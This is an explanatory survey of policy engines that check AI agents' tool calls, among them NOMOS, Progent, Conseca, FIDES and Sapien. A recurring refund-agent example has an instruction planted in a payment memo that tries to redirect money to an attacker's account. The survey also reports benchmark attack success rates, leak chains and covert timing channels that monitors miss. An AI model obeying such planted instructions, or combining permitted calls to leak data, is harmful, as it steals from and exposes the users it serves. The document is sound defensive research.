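The Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package from Microsoft, combines several of these checks. It is designed to sit between an MCP client and its servers, and was in public preview as of April 2026. Before the model reads any tool definitions, the toolkit scans them for hidden instructions and for names that imitate other tools. It then evaluates every call against rules, which can be written in Cedar or two other formats, and returns a decision to allow the call, deny it or request approval. It also inspects the server's response before the agent receives it.

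Each agent has a cryptographic identity and a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which falls after violations and can recover with good behavior. The score is weak evidence about the next call, because a prompt injection can redirect an agent with a perfect record. The scan for hidden instructions can catch a malicious tool on first contact, which pinning the tool's definition can't, but scanning is less certain than pinning and may miss an unfamiliar attack.

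To show why such checks are necessary, Microsoft tested agents whose only safeguard was safety instructions in their prompts, using 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones. It reported a violation rate of 26.67%, which it describes as more than one in four adversarial scenarios. The test was small and internal, and it didn't include the toolkit, so it doesn't show how often the toolkit misses violations.

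Microsoft lists three risks that the toolkit only partly covers: leaked credentials, instructions that redirect an agent mid-task, and unregistered MCP servers. The toolkit also checks each call separately, so as of April 2026 it couldn't detect a harmful sequence of individually permitted calls.

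## Where the rules come from

A fixed set of rules for the refund agent applies the same `send_money` permission to every task. Refunds fail without the tool, so the rules have to allow it. The agent can then also send money when the worker only wants a summary of last week's payments, and an attacker could steal money by hiding an instruction in a memo line. Limits on amounts and recipients reduce the possible loss, but they still let the agent make payments during a task that requires none.

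*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) measured both sides of this dilemma with an agent that manages files and email. With no rules, the agent completed an average of 14.0 out of 20 tasks. It completed none under a policy that blocked every change, because each task involved writing something. Under a policy that blocked only deletions, it completed 12.2, but it still obeyed a planted email that asked it to forward messages about security flaws, even in tasks where forwarding was inappropriate.

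A rule writer can get the missing information from the company's written procedures, which determine whom the agent may pay, or from the user's request, which determines whether this task involves a payment.

### Writing gates by hand

Companies often put their policy in the model's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an alternative on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The airline's policy restricts cancellations and changes, but its tools carry out any well-formed call, including those the policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

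Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates, which are short programs that read a proposed call and the current database before the call runs. One rejects cancellations that the fare, timing and insurance rules don't allow. The others check baggage updates, keep the number of passengers fixed, and require the agent to read a record before changing it. The gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat showed almost the same gain. Blocking actions helped because a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail, while a refusal leaves the agent a chance to find a permitted solution. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, which check the booking itself, and in at most one of 16 without them.

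Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, none of which appeared in the benchmark's reference solutions. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them were in the reference solutions. Operators need to count false blocks for each rule separately, because the overall result can be good even when one rule mostly blocks correct calls.

If a gate crashes, the harness logs the error and runs the call anyway. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that a bug in a gate wouldn't block legitimate work, much as Cedar skips a rule that causes an error. The gates also allow every call that none of them rejects, so they work as a denylist and don't cover new tools. In the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools themselves reject forbidden calls, gates didn't improve results. A company that controls its tools' code can put the checks in the tools instead.

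### Compiling a policy document

Writing gates by hand takes an engineer's time whenever the policy changes. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that turns a policy document into rules in four steps:

1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing from a fixed list of conditions such as "the user has confirmed". It does this five times, and a rule survives only if a majority of the attempts produce it.
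3. A program compares each candidate with the definitions of the tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't work.
4. A program writes out the final rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The third step was essential. The model turned a retail policy's instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. Other candidate rules tested arguments that the tool doesn't have. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidates for the airline policy and 13% for the retail policy. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't function.

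A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked the request if the bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found this mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

Once compiled, the rules run without a model. They rely on facts from tool results and the user's own messages, not the agent's claims, so the agent can't unlock a payment by asserting that the user approved it. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. The share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Part of the airline drop came from the agent making fewer changes, 116 instead of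 353. Its task success rate was still 47.6%, compared with 39.2% without the rules, although the difference on single attempts could be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues also built a checker in which a model reads the whole conversation before each call that changes data. Its task success was about the same as with the compiled rules, but it needed 347 model calls across 250 airline conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer on average. Compiling the policy into rules took 40 model calls, after which each decision took about 3 microseconds. When the checker used a local model, its results were well below those of the rules.

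NOMOS, like the handwritten gates, blocks only what its rules cover. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations concerned two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. The rules also blocked some legitimate requests. The airline's policy bans changes to basic economy flights, but a separate clause allows cabin upgrades on them. The compiled rule blocked those upgrades. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it.

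### When the right target is something the agent has to find

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. The one for the bank allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history. Here are the results with an open-weight model as the agent:

| Setting | Attack success, without and with rules | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with rules |
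|---|---|---|
| Bank | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Travel agency | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

The rules made the Slack agent nearly useless. Its ordinary tasks involve opening links that colleagues posted or writing to channels that the agent found itself. A rule that allows only targets named in the user's own messages blocks these targets along with an attacker's link, because the user named none of them.

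For the refund agent, the bank's rule looks more suitable because Adler is in the payment history, but the attacker is in it too, having had to pay the company something to plant an instruction in a memo line. Yu and colleagues warn about this weakness, which AgentDojo can't test because its attackers can only edit text in existing records. Even so, in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the rule let the agent respond to a planted instruction by paying someone already in the history.

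### Generating rules from the request

A company's policy can't specify whether a worker wanted a payment made today, so Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a policy written for each task. Before the agent starts, a separate model writes this policy from the worker's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. That model never reads incoming emails or tool results, so text planted in them can't change the rules. Ordinary code then enforces the policy and blocks any action it doesn't allow.

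In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets it send mail from Alice's address to colleagues with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deleting anything. Each rule includes a plain-English reason that Alice or an auditor can read. With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 test tasks, about as many as under the fixed policy that blocked only deletions. Conseca also blocked the planted request to forward messages, except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

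Developers have to decide how much context to trust. If the policy model may read the company's address book, it can limit emails to one team instead of the whole company, but an attacker who can add an entry there can then try to influence the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian also acknowledge that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes the design for assuming the policy model is safe, and notes that a hijacked agent could combine permitted actions to do harm.

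For the refund request, Conseca's policy also couldn't specify the recipient, because Adler's name and account number appear only in the payment records, which Conseca treats as untrusted. The policy could still allow `send_money` and perhaps cap the amount.

### Updating the rules as the agent works

Progent, the policy engine by Shi and colleagues, lets a model revise the policy during the task. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. When a call is refused, the rule's fallback can return an error message, ask the user or stop the agent. As in Cedar, forbid rules override allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

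After a tool call, a model first decides whether the result could require a change to the policy. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so planted text can't influence this step. If the answer is yes, the model then reads the result and proposes a new policy. This second step is open to manipulation, so Progent compares the proposal with the current policy before applying it. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

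*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and Progent applies it automatically. Anything else is an expansion and requires approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Here it looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't, much as Cedar Analysis does when someone edits a rule set.

Suppose that Progent starts the refund task with policy P1 below. The agent lists last week's transactions and finds Adler's duplicate charge, and the model proposes P2. The agent then looks up Adler's older payments, where a planted memo asks for refunds to go to account 9051. The memo fools the model into proposing P3. Only the rule for `send_money` changes:

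```
P1: allow send_money when amount <= 500
P2: allow send_money when to_account == "adler-4417"
                      and amount <= 80
P3: allow send_money when to_account in ["adler-4417", "acct-9051"]
                      and amount <= 80
```

To compare P2 with P1, the solver looks for a payment to Adler of at most $80 that is also above $500. It finds none, so P2 is a narrowing and takes effect at once. For P3, it finds a payment of $80 to account 9051, which P3 allows and P2 doesn't. P3 is therefore an expansion, and Progent holds it for approval. If the approver refuses, P2 stays in force and the engine blocks the attacker's payment.

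Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, whatever the model reads. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It protects the user only as well as the starting policy does. If the planted memo had been in the first list of transactions, the model might have proposed allowing payments only to account 9051. P1 allowed payments to any account, so this change would also have narrowed the policy, and Progent would have applied it without asking anyone.

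A stricter starting policy would leave out `send_money` until the agent knows the recipient. Allowing a payment to Adler would then expand the policy, and the approver would see the account number. But the guarantee also fails if the approver accepts the wrong account. Shi and colleagues acknowledge both dangers and exclude attacks that need no extra permission, such as text that persuades a travel-booking agent to choose the attacker's hotel from several valid ones.

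### How well generated rules work

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy model, 1.0% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 39.9% when the agent had no defense. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate was 3.9% with Progent and 70.3% without it. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent.

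In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked no expansions, and the results show how well the model writes rules rather than what the guarantee adds. Most of the protection came from the starting policy, since attack success on AgentDojo was already down to 2.5% when Shi and colleagues never updated it. When a careful person reviewed the starting policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so the review wouldn't have interrupted the user often.

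Two later comparisons are less favorable, though both come from teams presenting competing systems. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open-weight model. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the share of tasks completed without an attack also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%. All 16 remaining successful attacks occurred in tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill or make a refund without giving the account number. A policy written from such a request can't specify the recipient, so it allowed the attacker's account. The NOMOS rules blocked every payment to the attacker in those tasks, but in one task they also blocked payment of the real bill, because its account number appeared only in the bill.

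*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. With DeepSeek-v4-pro and no attack, the agent completed 76.7% of tasks without a defense and 21.7% with Progent. On AgentDojo, the same model's completion rate fell only from 87.8% to 81.6%. Generated rules seem to work well when the request describes most of the task, and poorly when the agent has to discover what to do along the way.

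### One plan per task

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) uses one model call per task, which avoids the delay of a model call after every step. Before the agent reads any data, a model turns the user's request into an intent graph, which lists the steps the task should need, their order, the tools for each step, and any argument values that the request determines. Ordinary code then compares each tool call with the graph in a median of 5.7 microseconds.

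Shavit replayed old AgentDojo recordings of GPT-4o through different versions of this check. The attacks had succeeded in 45.7% of the recorded runs. The list of tools alone would have reduced this to 9.6%, counting an attack as stopped if the check caught its first harmful step. Adding the conditions on arguments would have reduced it to 4.3%, and adding the order of steps would have reduced it to 2.0%. But checking the order also raised the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 31.1%, because agents often do legitimate steps in an order that the plan didn't include.

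Two changes reduced the false alarms. The first exempts tools that only read the user's own data, since an attacker gains nothing from a read until the agent sends or changes something. Loading a web page isn't exempt, because the address can carry data out. The second passes each flagged call to a reasoning model, which sees the request, the plan and earlier calls but no tool results. Using the tool list, the argument conditions and the exemption for reads, the check flagged at least one call in 27.6% of harmless tasks. Adding the reasoning model lowered this to 21.1%, and the model overruled none of the 226 flagged harmful calls. It took about 3.6 seconds per flagged call.

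A much simpler defense, AgentDojo's tool filter, nearly matches this. Before the agent starts, a model picks the tools that the task needs and removes the rest. On the same test tasks, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of runs with the filter, and the agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, up from 67.1% without it. These figures come from complete runs, whereas a replay can't show whether the agent would have found another way to finish the task or carry out the attack. The filter did worse in Yu and colleagues' banking tests with a different model, where 11.8% of attacks succeeded and completed tasks fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. It also can't protect a refund, because that task needs `send_money` and the filter doesn't check the recipient.

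Shavit tried to replace the replays with live runs using GPT-5.2, but the agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 undefended runs. The measured benefit therefore applies to agents as easy to manipulate as the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Using both sources

Company rules and task rules fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. The company's policy can limit refunds to $500 and to known customers in every task, and the task's policy can remove `send_money` when the worker only wants a summary. A call should then run only if both policies allow it.

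Progent supports company-wide rules, which it checks first, and it uses the task's rules only if no company rule applies. A company rule that allows refunds up to $500 would allow them even during the summary task. To prevent this, the company has to write the limit as a rule that forbids refunds over $500, as in Cedar, which leaves smaller refunds to the task's policy.

Zhang and colleagues' ActGov also has both layers. It limits each task to the tools and resources that the request needs, and applies a fixed set of rules to every task, such as a ban on sending data out because of instructions in untrusted content. A model drafts the fixed rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of attacks. A solver then searches for situations where the draft would violate a stated security requirement. People review the result, and the rules don't change once the agent is in use. While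 the agent works, a model still classifies some facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, but fixed code makes the decision.

On AgentDyn with DeepSeek-v4-pro, ActGov reduced attack success from 8.6% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 60.0% of its tasks with ActGov and 21.7% with Progent. However, Zhang and colleagues had developed ActGov's rules on other cases from the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage. When they used the rules developed on AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its tasks.

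## Rules that depend on what has already happened

The refund agent is allowed to read the payment records and email customers because its job requires both. If a policy engine checks each call separately, it will also allow the agent to read the records and then email all of them to one customer, which leaks private data. To prevent this, a rule has to take earlier calls into account.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 483 test cases built around such combinations. Each is a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looks harmless by itself. In one, the agent compresses an important document, deletes the original because a compressed copy exists, and later clears out old archives to save space, which destroys the only remaining copy. Across eight agents, the attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average. A prompt telling the agent to weigh harms and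 benefits before each call lowered the rate by up to 28.8 percentage points at first, but much of that gain disappeared as the attacker adapted. The attacker types the requests, as someone who has taken over a user's account could, and the agent receives the earlier steps as a ready-made history. The experiment therefore tests how well models detect that a chain is leading to harm, and doesn't evaluate any policy engine.

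The simplest remedy is a rule that takes earlier actions into account. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops any program that tries to send one.

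This rule is too strict for the refund agent, which has to read the payment records before it can email Adler about her refund. A usable rule has to allow an email about Adler's refund but block one containing everyone's payments.

### Labels that follow the data

One approach is to attach provenance labels to data and carry them along as the agent uses it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write such rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Their engine, FORGE, can block leaks with this policy, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

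```
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
```

The first line denies an action that sends data outside if untrusted content may have influenced the action and the data may contain a secret. The other lines define the two labels. An event gets a label either directly, because it is a sensitive or untrusted input, or from an earlier event that it depends on. The second case is recursive, so a label passes through any number of intermediate steps.

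Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document. An instruction planted in the document leads the agent to open an internal file and try to email the contents to an outsider. FORGE has labeled the document untrusted and the file sensitive. The email depends on both, so it gets both labels and FORGE blocks it, whether or not the model detected the attack. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, the email would carry only the untrusted label and FORGE would allow it.

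To find these dependencies, FORGE keeps a graph of all messages, tool calls and results. An observer can't tell which parts of a prompt a model actually used, so FORGE treats each output as dependent on everything in the prompt. An unnecessary link in the graph can make FORGE block an action it should allow, and a missing link can hide a leak. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that no denied action runs therefore holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant dependency.

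In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent whose prompt warned it against leaking data sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them and still completed the harmless version of the task every time. On a customer-service benchmark, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

### When labels spread too far

The leak rule would also block Adler's confirmation. The payment records are untrusted because they contain memo lines that strangers wrote, and sensitive because they contain customers' payments. After the agent reads them, everything it writes carries both labels, including a one-line email telling Adler about her own refund. Researchers call this problem label creep.

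More detailed labels don't necessarily solve it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list who may read a piece of data. When an agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose staff and Adler may read Adler's record, and staff and a customer called Baker may read Baker's. An email based on both gets the label

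{staff, Adler} ∩ {staff, Baker} = {staff},

so the agent can no longer write to either customer. Every further record can only shorten the list. *APPA* (2026) includes a proof that such labels keep tightening until they reach a fixed point, after which further reading changes nothing.

Costa and colleagues measured how such rules affect task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o with no attacks. Their basic agent puts one label on the whole conversation and blocks important actions once that label is "untrusted". They also built FIDES, which is designed to keep untrusted data out of the conversation.

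| Setting | Tasks completed without rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES checks the label on each part of a tool's result. If a part is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool. For the refund, a company could label the account numbers and amounts as trusted and the memo lines as untrusted. The agent would then find Adler's duplicate charge without reading the memo lines, so an instruction planted in one of them couldn't influence it.

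Sometimes the agent needs to know what a variable contains. FIDES can then ask a second model, which has no tools, a question about the contents and restrict the answer to "yes" or "no". An attacker who controls the text can still cause a false answer, but one bit is too little to carry a planted instruction, so a policy can allow later actions to depend on the answer. This is a form of declassification, a controlled way of relaxing a label.

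A manual review found no successful attack against either agent when the rules were on. FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent in every setting except travel, where the rules already permitted most tools after the agent had read untrusted text and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled the variables better and completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some failures were unavoidable under these rules. Several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which a rule against acting on untrusted text forbids.

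CaMeL, another system from 2025, also uses two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the pattern, in which a privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model processes untrusted data but has no tools. In CaMeL, the plan for the tool calls is a program in a restricted version of Python. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks that origin before each call, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). Text in an email can therefore become an argument to a call but can't add a step to the program. This makes CaMeL a poor fit for tasks where the agent has to work out what to do as it goes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also warns that features inherited from Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to prove where information can flow.

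Companies can reduce label creep by dividing the work among agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks without a language model and measured the share of tool calls that involved a "sensitive" label. The share fell when agents could pass data directly to each other instead of through a coordinator, because a coordinator picks up the labels of everything it forwards. It also fell when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. But the number of direct links grows quickly as agents are added, and each link needs monitoring. Labels kept spreading even in the ideal layout, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that declassification is needed as well.

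Another option is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the label creep for an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, with a miss rate of 3.9% of runs. This gives up the certainty that made labels attractive. Planning can help without losing that certainty. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), an agent that knew the labels and rules in advance completed more tasks, with less human oversight, than agents that followed the same rules without knowing them.

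Palumbo and colleagues also compared policies on AgentDojo. When they repeated the user's request in the prompt without enforcing a policy, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of cases and the agent completed 83.7% of tasks when there was no attack. Adding their provenance policy reduced attack success to 0.9% and task completion to 62.5%. A conventional information-flow policy gave similar security, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks.

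### What a monitor of past events can enforce

Schneider's paper explains why these systems have to block too much. It considers monitors that watch a program run and stop it before it breaks a policy. They know what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it would have done with different data. Let Π be the set of all runs a program can produce. Such a monitor can enforce a policy *P* only if there is a test *p* on single runs such that

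*P*(Π) is true exactly when *p*(σ) is true for every run σ in Π.

A policy must meet two further conditions. Once a run has failed the test, no continuation may make it acceptable, because the monitor has no information about later steps. And every violation must become apparent after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and noted that it can't enforce all of them.

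The rule "no payment before the agent has read the records" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing any payment that comes too early. The rule "every refund is followed by a confirmation email" is not a safety property, because after any refund the agent might still send the email. A monitor can't enforce this second rule by refusing calls, since the agent breaks it by leaving a call out.

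Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose the refund agent reads a confidential file about a merger, then sends a customer a harmless greeting at nine o'clock. If it would have sent the greeting at nine whatever the file said, the customer learns nothing. If it would have waited until ten had the merger been cancelled, the time of the email reveals that the merger is still on. The log is the same in both cases, because the record of a single run doesn't include what the agent would have done with a different file.

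A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy that it can check. The ban on sending after reading, for example, prevents the leak through timing but also blocks thousands of harmless emails. FIDES provides a weaker guarantee to avoid blocking so many harmless actions. It controls data that the agent copies into a call, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes or when. Costa and colleagues judged that closing these covert channels would in practice mean banning public actions after the agent has read anything confidential.

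Schneider's result helps companies with several layers of rules. If two monitors check the same agent, together they enforce both policies, and neither can undo the other's refusals.

Schneider assumed that the monitor can stop every action it observes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An agent's harness can hold a call to `send_money`, but it can only log a web search that the model provider runs on its own servers, so a rule about such searches can affect only what the agent does next.

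### Sapien and the refund

A policy that Conseca or Progent writes before the task can't name the refund's recipient, because only the payment records identify her. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an engine whose rules can refer to results that don't exist yet. A model writes the policy before the agent starts, using only the request and the tools' documentation. A condition such as "the account that the records show was charged twice" is therefore fixed before anyone knows the account number.

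A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of calls. It is based on regular expressions, a notation that programmers use for patterns in text. Here is a simplified policy for the request to refund the customer who was charged twice last week and email her a confirmation:

```
list_transactions(period="last week")@txns
. send_money(to_account=PREDICATE(charged_twice),
             amount=PREDICATE(duplicate_amount))@refund
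. send_email(to=PREDICATE(refunded_customer),
             body=PREDICATE(only_confirms_refund))
```

A dot means "then", so the three calls must come in this order. Other symbols allow a choice between calls, repetition, or two subtasks whose steps may alternate. `@txns` saves the first call's arguments and result under that name, so that later conditions can use them. Each `PREDICATE` refers to a short Python function, which the model also writes. This one checks the account:

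```
def charged_twice(account):
    charges = [(t.account, t.amount) for t in txns.result]
    return any(a == account and charges.count((a, x)) > 1
               for a, x in charges)
```

Code can't decide whether the email's text only confirms the refund. For conditions like this, the function can ask a judge model a yes-or-no question and give it only the values it needs, here the email and the refund details. An instruction planted in those values might make the judge wrongly answer "yes", but that answer satisfies only this one condition, and the email must still go to the refunded customer.

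Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a set of numbered states connected by permitted calls. For this policy, the agent starts in state 0 and each allowed call moves it one state forward. Suppose last week's records include a memo asking for refunds to go to account 9051.

| Proposed call | Verdict | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `send_money`, $80 to Adler | deny: the agent hasn't read the records | 0 |
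| `list_transactions`, last week | allow | 1, records saved as `txns` |
| `send_money`, $80 to account 9051 | deny: no duplicate charge to this account | 1 |
| `send_money`, $80 to Adler | allow | 2, payment saved as `refund` |
| `send_money`, $80 to Adler again | deny: the policy has only one payment | 2 |
| `send_email`, confirmation to Adler | allow | 3 |

The first and fifth calls are identical to the permitted payment in the fourth row, so no rule about a single call could separate them.

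The policy still has a gap because each condition in Tiffany and colleagues' grammar tests one argument. If the owner of account 9051 had made two identical $1 purchases, that account would also pass `charged_twice`, and $80 would pass `duplicate_amount` because of Adler's charges. The engine would then allow $80 to go to the attacker. A tool that takes only a transaction number and looks up the account and amount itself would close the gap.

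Sometimes a call fits more than one place in a policy. Tiffany and colleagues describe an agent that has to forward an invoice from a company called Acme and answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks require searching the inbox. When the agent makes its first search, the engine can't determine which subtask the search belongs to, so it keeps both possibilities, each with its own saved results. When the agent later forwards a message, the engine drops the possibility in which that message isn't the Acme invoice. The engine allows a call as long as at least one remaining possibility permits it.

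Part of a policy can also be filled in later. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list on a certain web page, the first policy permits only loading that page. Sapien then gives the page's text to the policy model as a new instruction and adds the resulting rules to the policy. An attacker who can edit the page can therefore cause the model to write harmful rules. Tiffany and colleagues accept this risk because the user chose to delegate to that page, and the alternative would be to allow every tool once the page has loaded.

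### Testing Sapien against a hijacked agent

The usual attack success rate reflects both the strength of the policy and the model's own resistance to attack. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controls the agent and can make it propose any call. They also assumed that every judge model answers "yes", and that any later part of a policy permits everything if it is based on text the attacker could influence. They then examined whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. Automated checks, including a search by a model playing the attacker, settled some cases, and people decided the rest.

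The researchers used AgentDojo and Toolathlon. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks, which can take dozens of steps, and more than 600 tools from 32 applications. It includes no attacks, so they wrote 212 attacker goals that misuse the tools and data each task needs. For comparison, a model also wrote a plain allowlist of tool names for each task.

| Attacks | Blocked by tool allowlist | Blocked by Sapien |
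|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 cases, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 of these cases, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

An agent with no policy would score zero on this test. The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many attacks there need a tool that the user's task doesn't. On Toolathlon, where the attacks use the same tools as the task, the order of calls and the conditions on arguments matter much more. But the allowlist is a weak baseline. Conseca and Progent also restrict arguments, and this test doesn't show how much better Sapien would do than either.

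The attacks that got through fall into three groups:

| Why the policy allowed the attack | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| The difference lay in the meaning of content | 82.1% | 84% |
| The model wrote a looser policy than it could have | 1.8% | 16% |
| The policy left reading unrestricted | 16.1% | none |

In the largest group, the agent usually makes the right calls with the wrong content. In one Toolathlon case, the user asks for a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The agent writes the expected file in the right place, and no fixed condition can establish that the summary is false. Some of these attacks might fail in practice, since the test assumes that the attacker fools every judge. The AgentDojo figure also includes a goal that only requires the agent to output a certain sentence. This goal accounts for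 36% of the successful attacks there, and Sapien can't affect it because it involves no tool call.

Overly loose policies were more common on Toolathlon. Often the policy specified which folder the agent could write to but not which file, so an attacker could change other files in that folder. Better-written policies could fix this, whereas restricting what the agent reads would also block some legitimate searches.

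Sapien had little effect on ordinary work. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a policy. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. On a sample of 20 tasks with four models, agents completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures occurred because the policy model guessed at data it hadn't seen. One policy required a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the name in the database was "London Luxury".

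How often agents recovered from a refusal depended on the task. On Toolathlon, they recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, they recovered from only 31%, mostly because the refused call was the only way to make the one change the task required.

Sapien's main drawback is that tasks take longer. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, an average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, including 148 to write the policy, and 548 without a policy. On the short AgentDojo tasks, the average rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144, depending on the model. The fixed checks took less than a millisecond per call. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it needed 19.9% fewer steps with Sapien, probably because it can read the policy and use it as a plan, but this offset only part of the delay.

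Sapien also depends on a clear request and narrow tools. If the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, a policy for "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either of them. The conditions on arguments help little with tools that run arbitrary code. Tiffany and colleagues disabled Toolathlon's general Python tool in all their runs, including those without a policy.

### Engines with proofs

An engine that tracks past calls is more complicated than one that checks each call separately, and a tracking mistake can leave a gap in enforcement that no one notices. Two recent systems use Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to rule out some of these mistakes.

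Tether, which runs shell commands in a disposable copy of the file system, keeps a label for every file. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report to a website, then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload. The copy gives the report the inventory's "sensitive" label, so Tether blocks the second upload. Copying a file doesn't put its contents into the agent's prompt, so the agent's other work stays unlabeled, which limits label creep.

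Sistla and colleagues proved seven statements about the policy they used in their tests, including that secret data never reaches another computer and that an agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs cover sequences of any length, which testing can't do.

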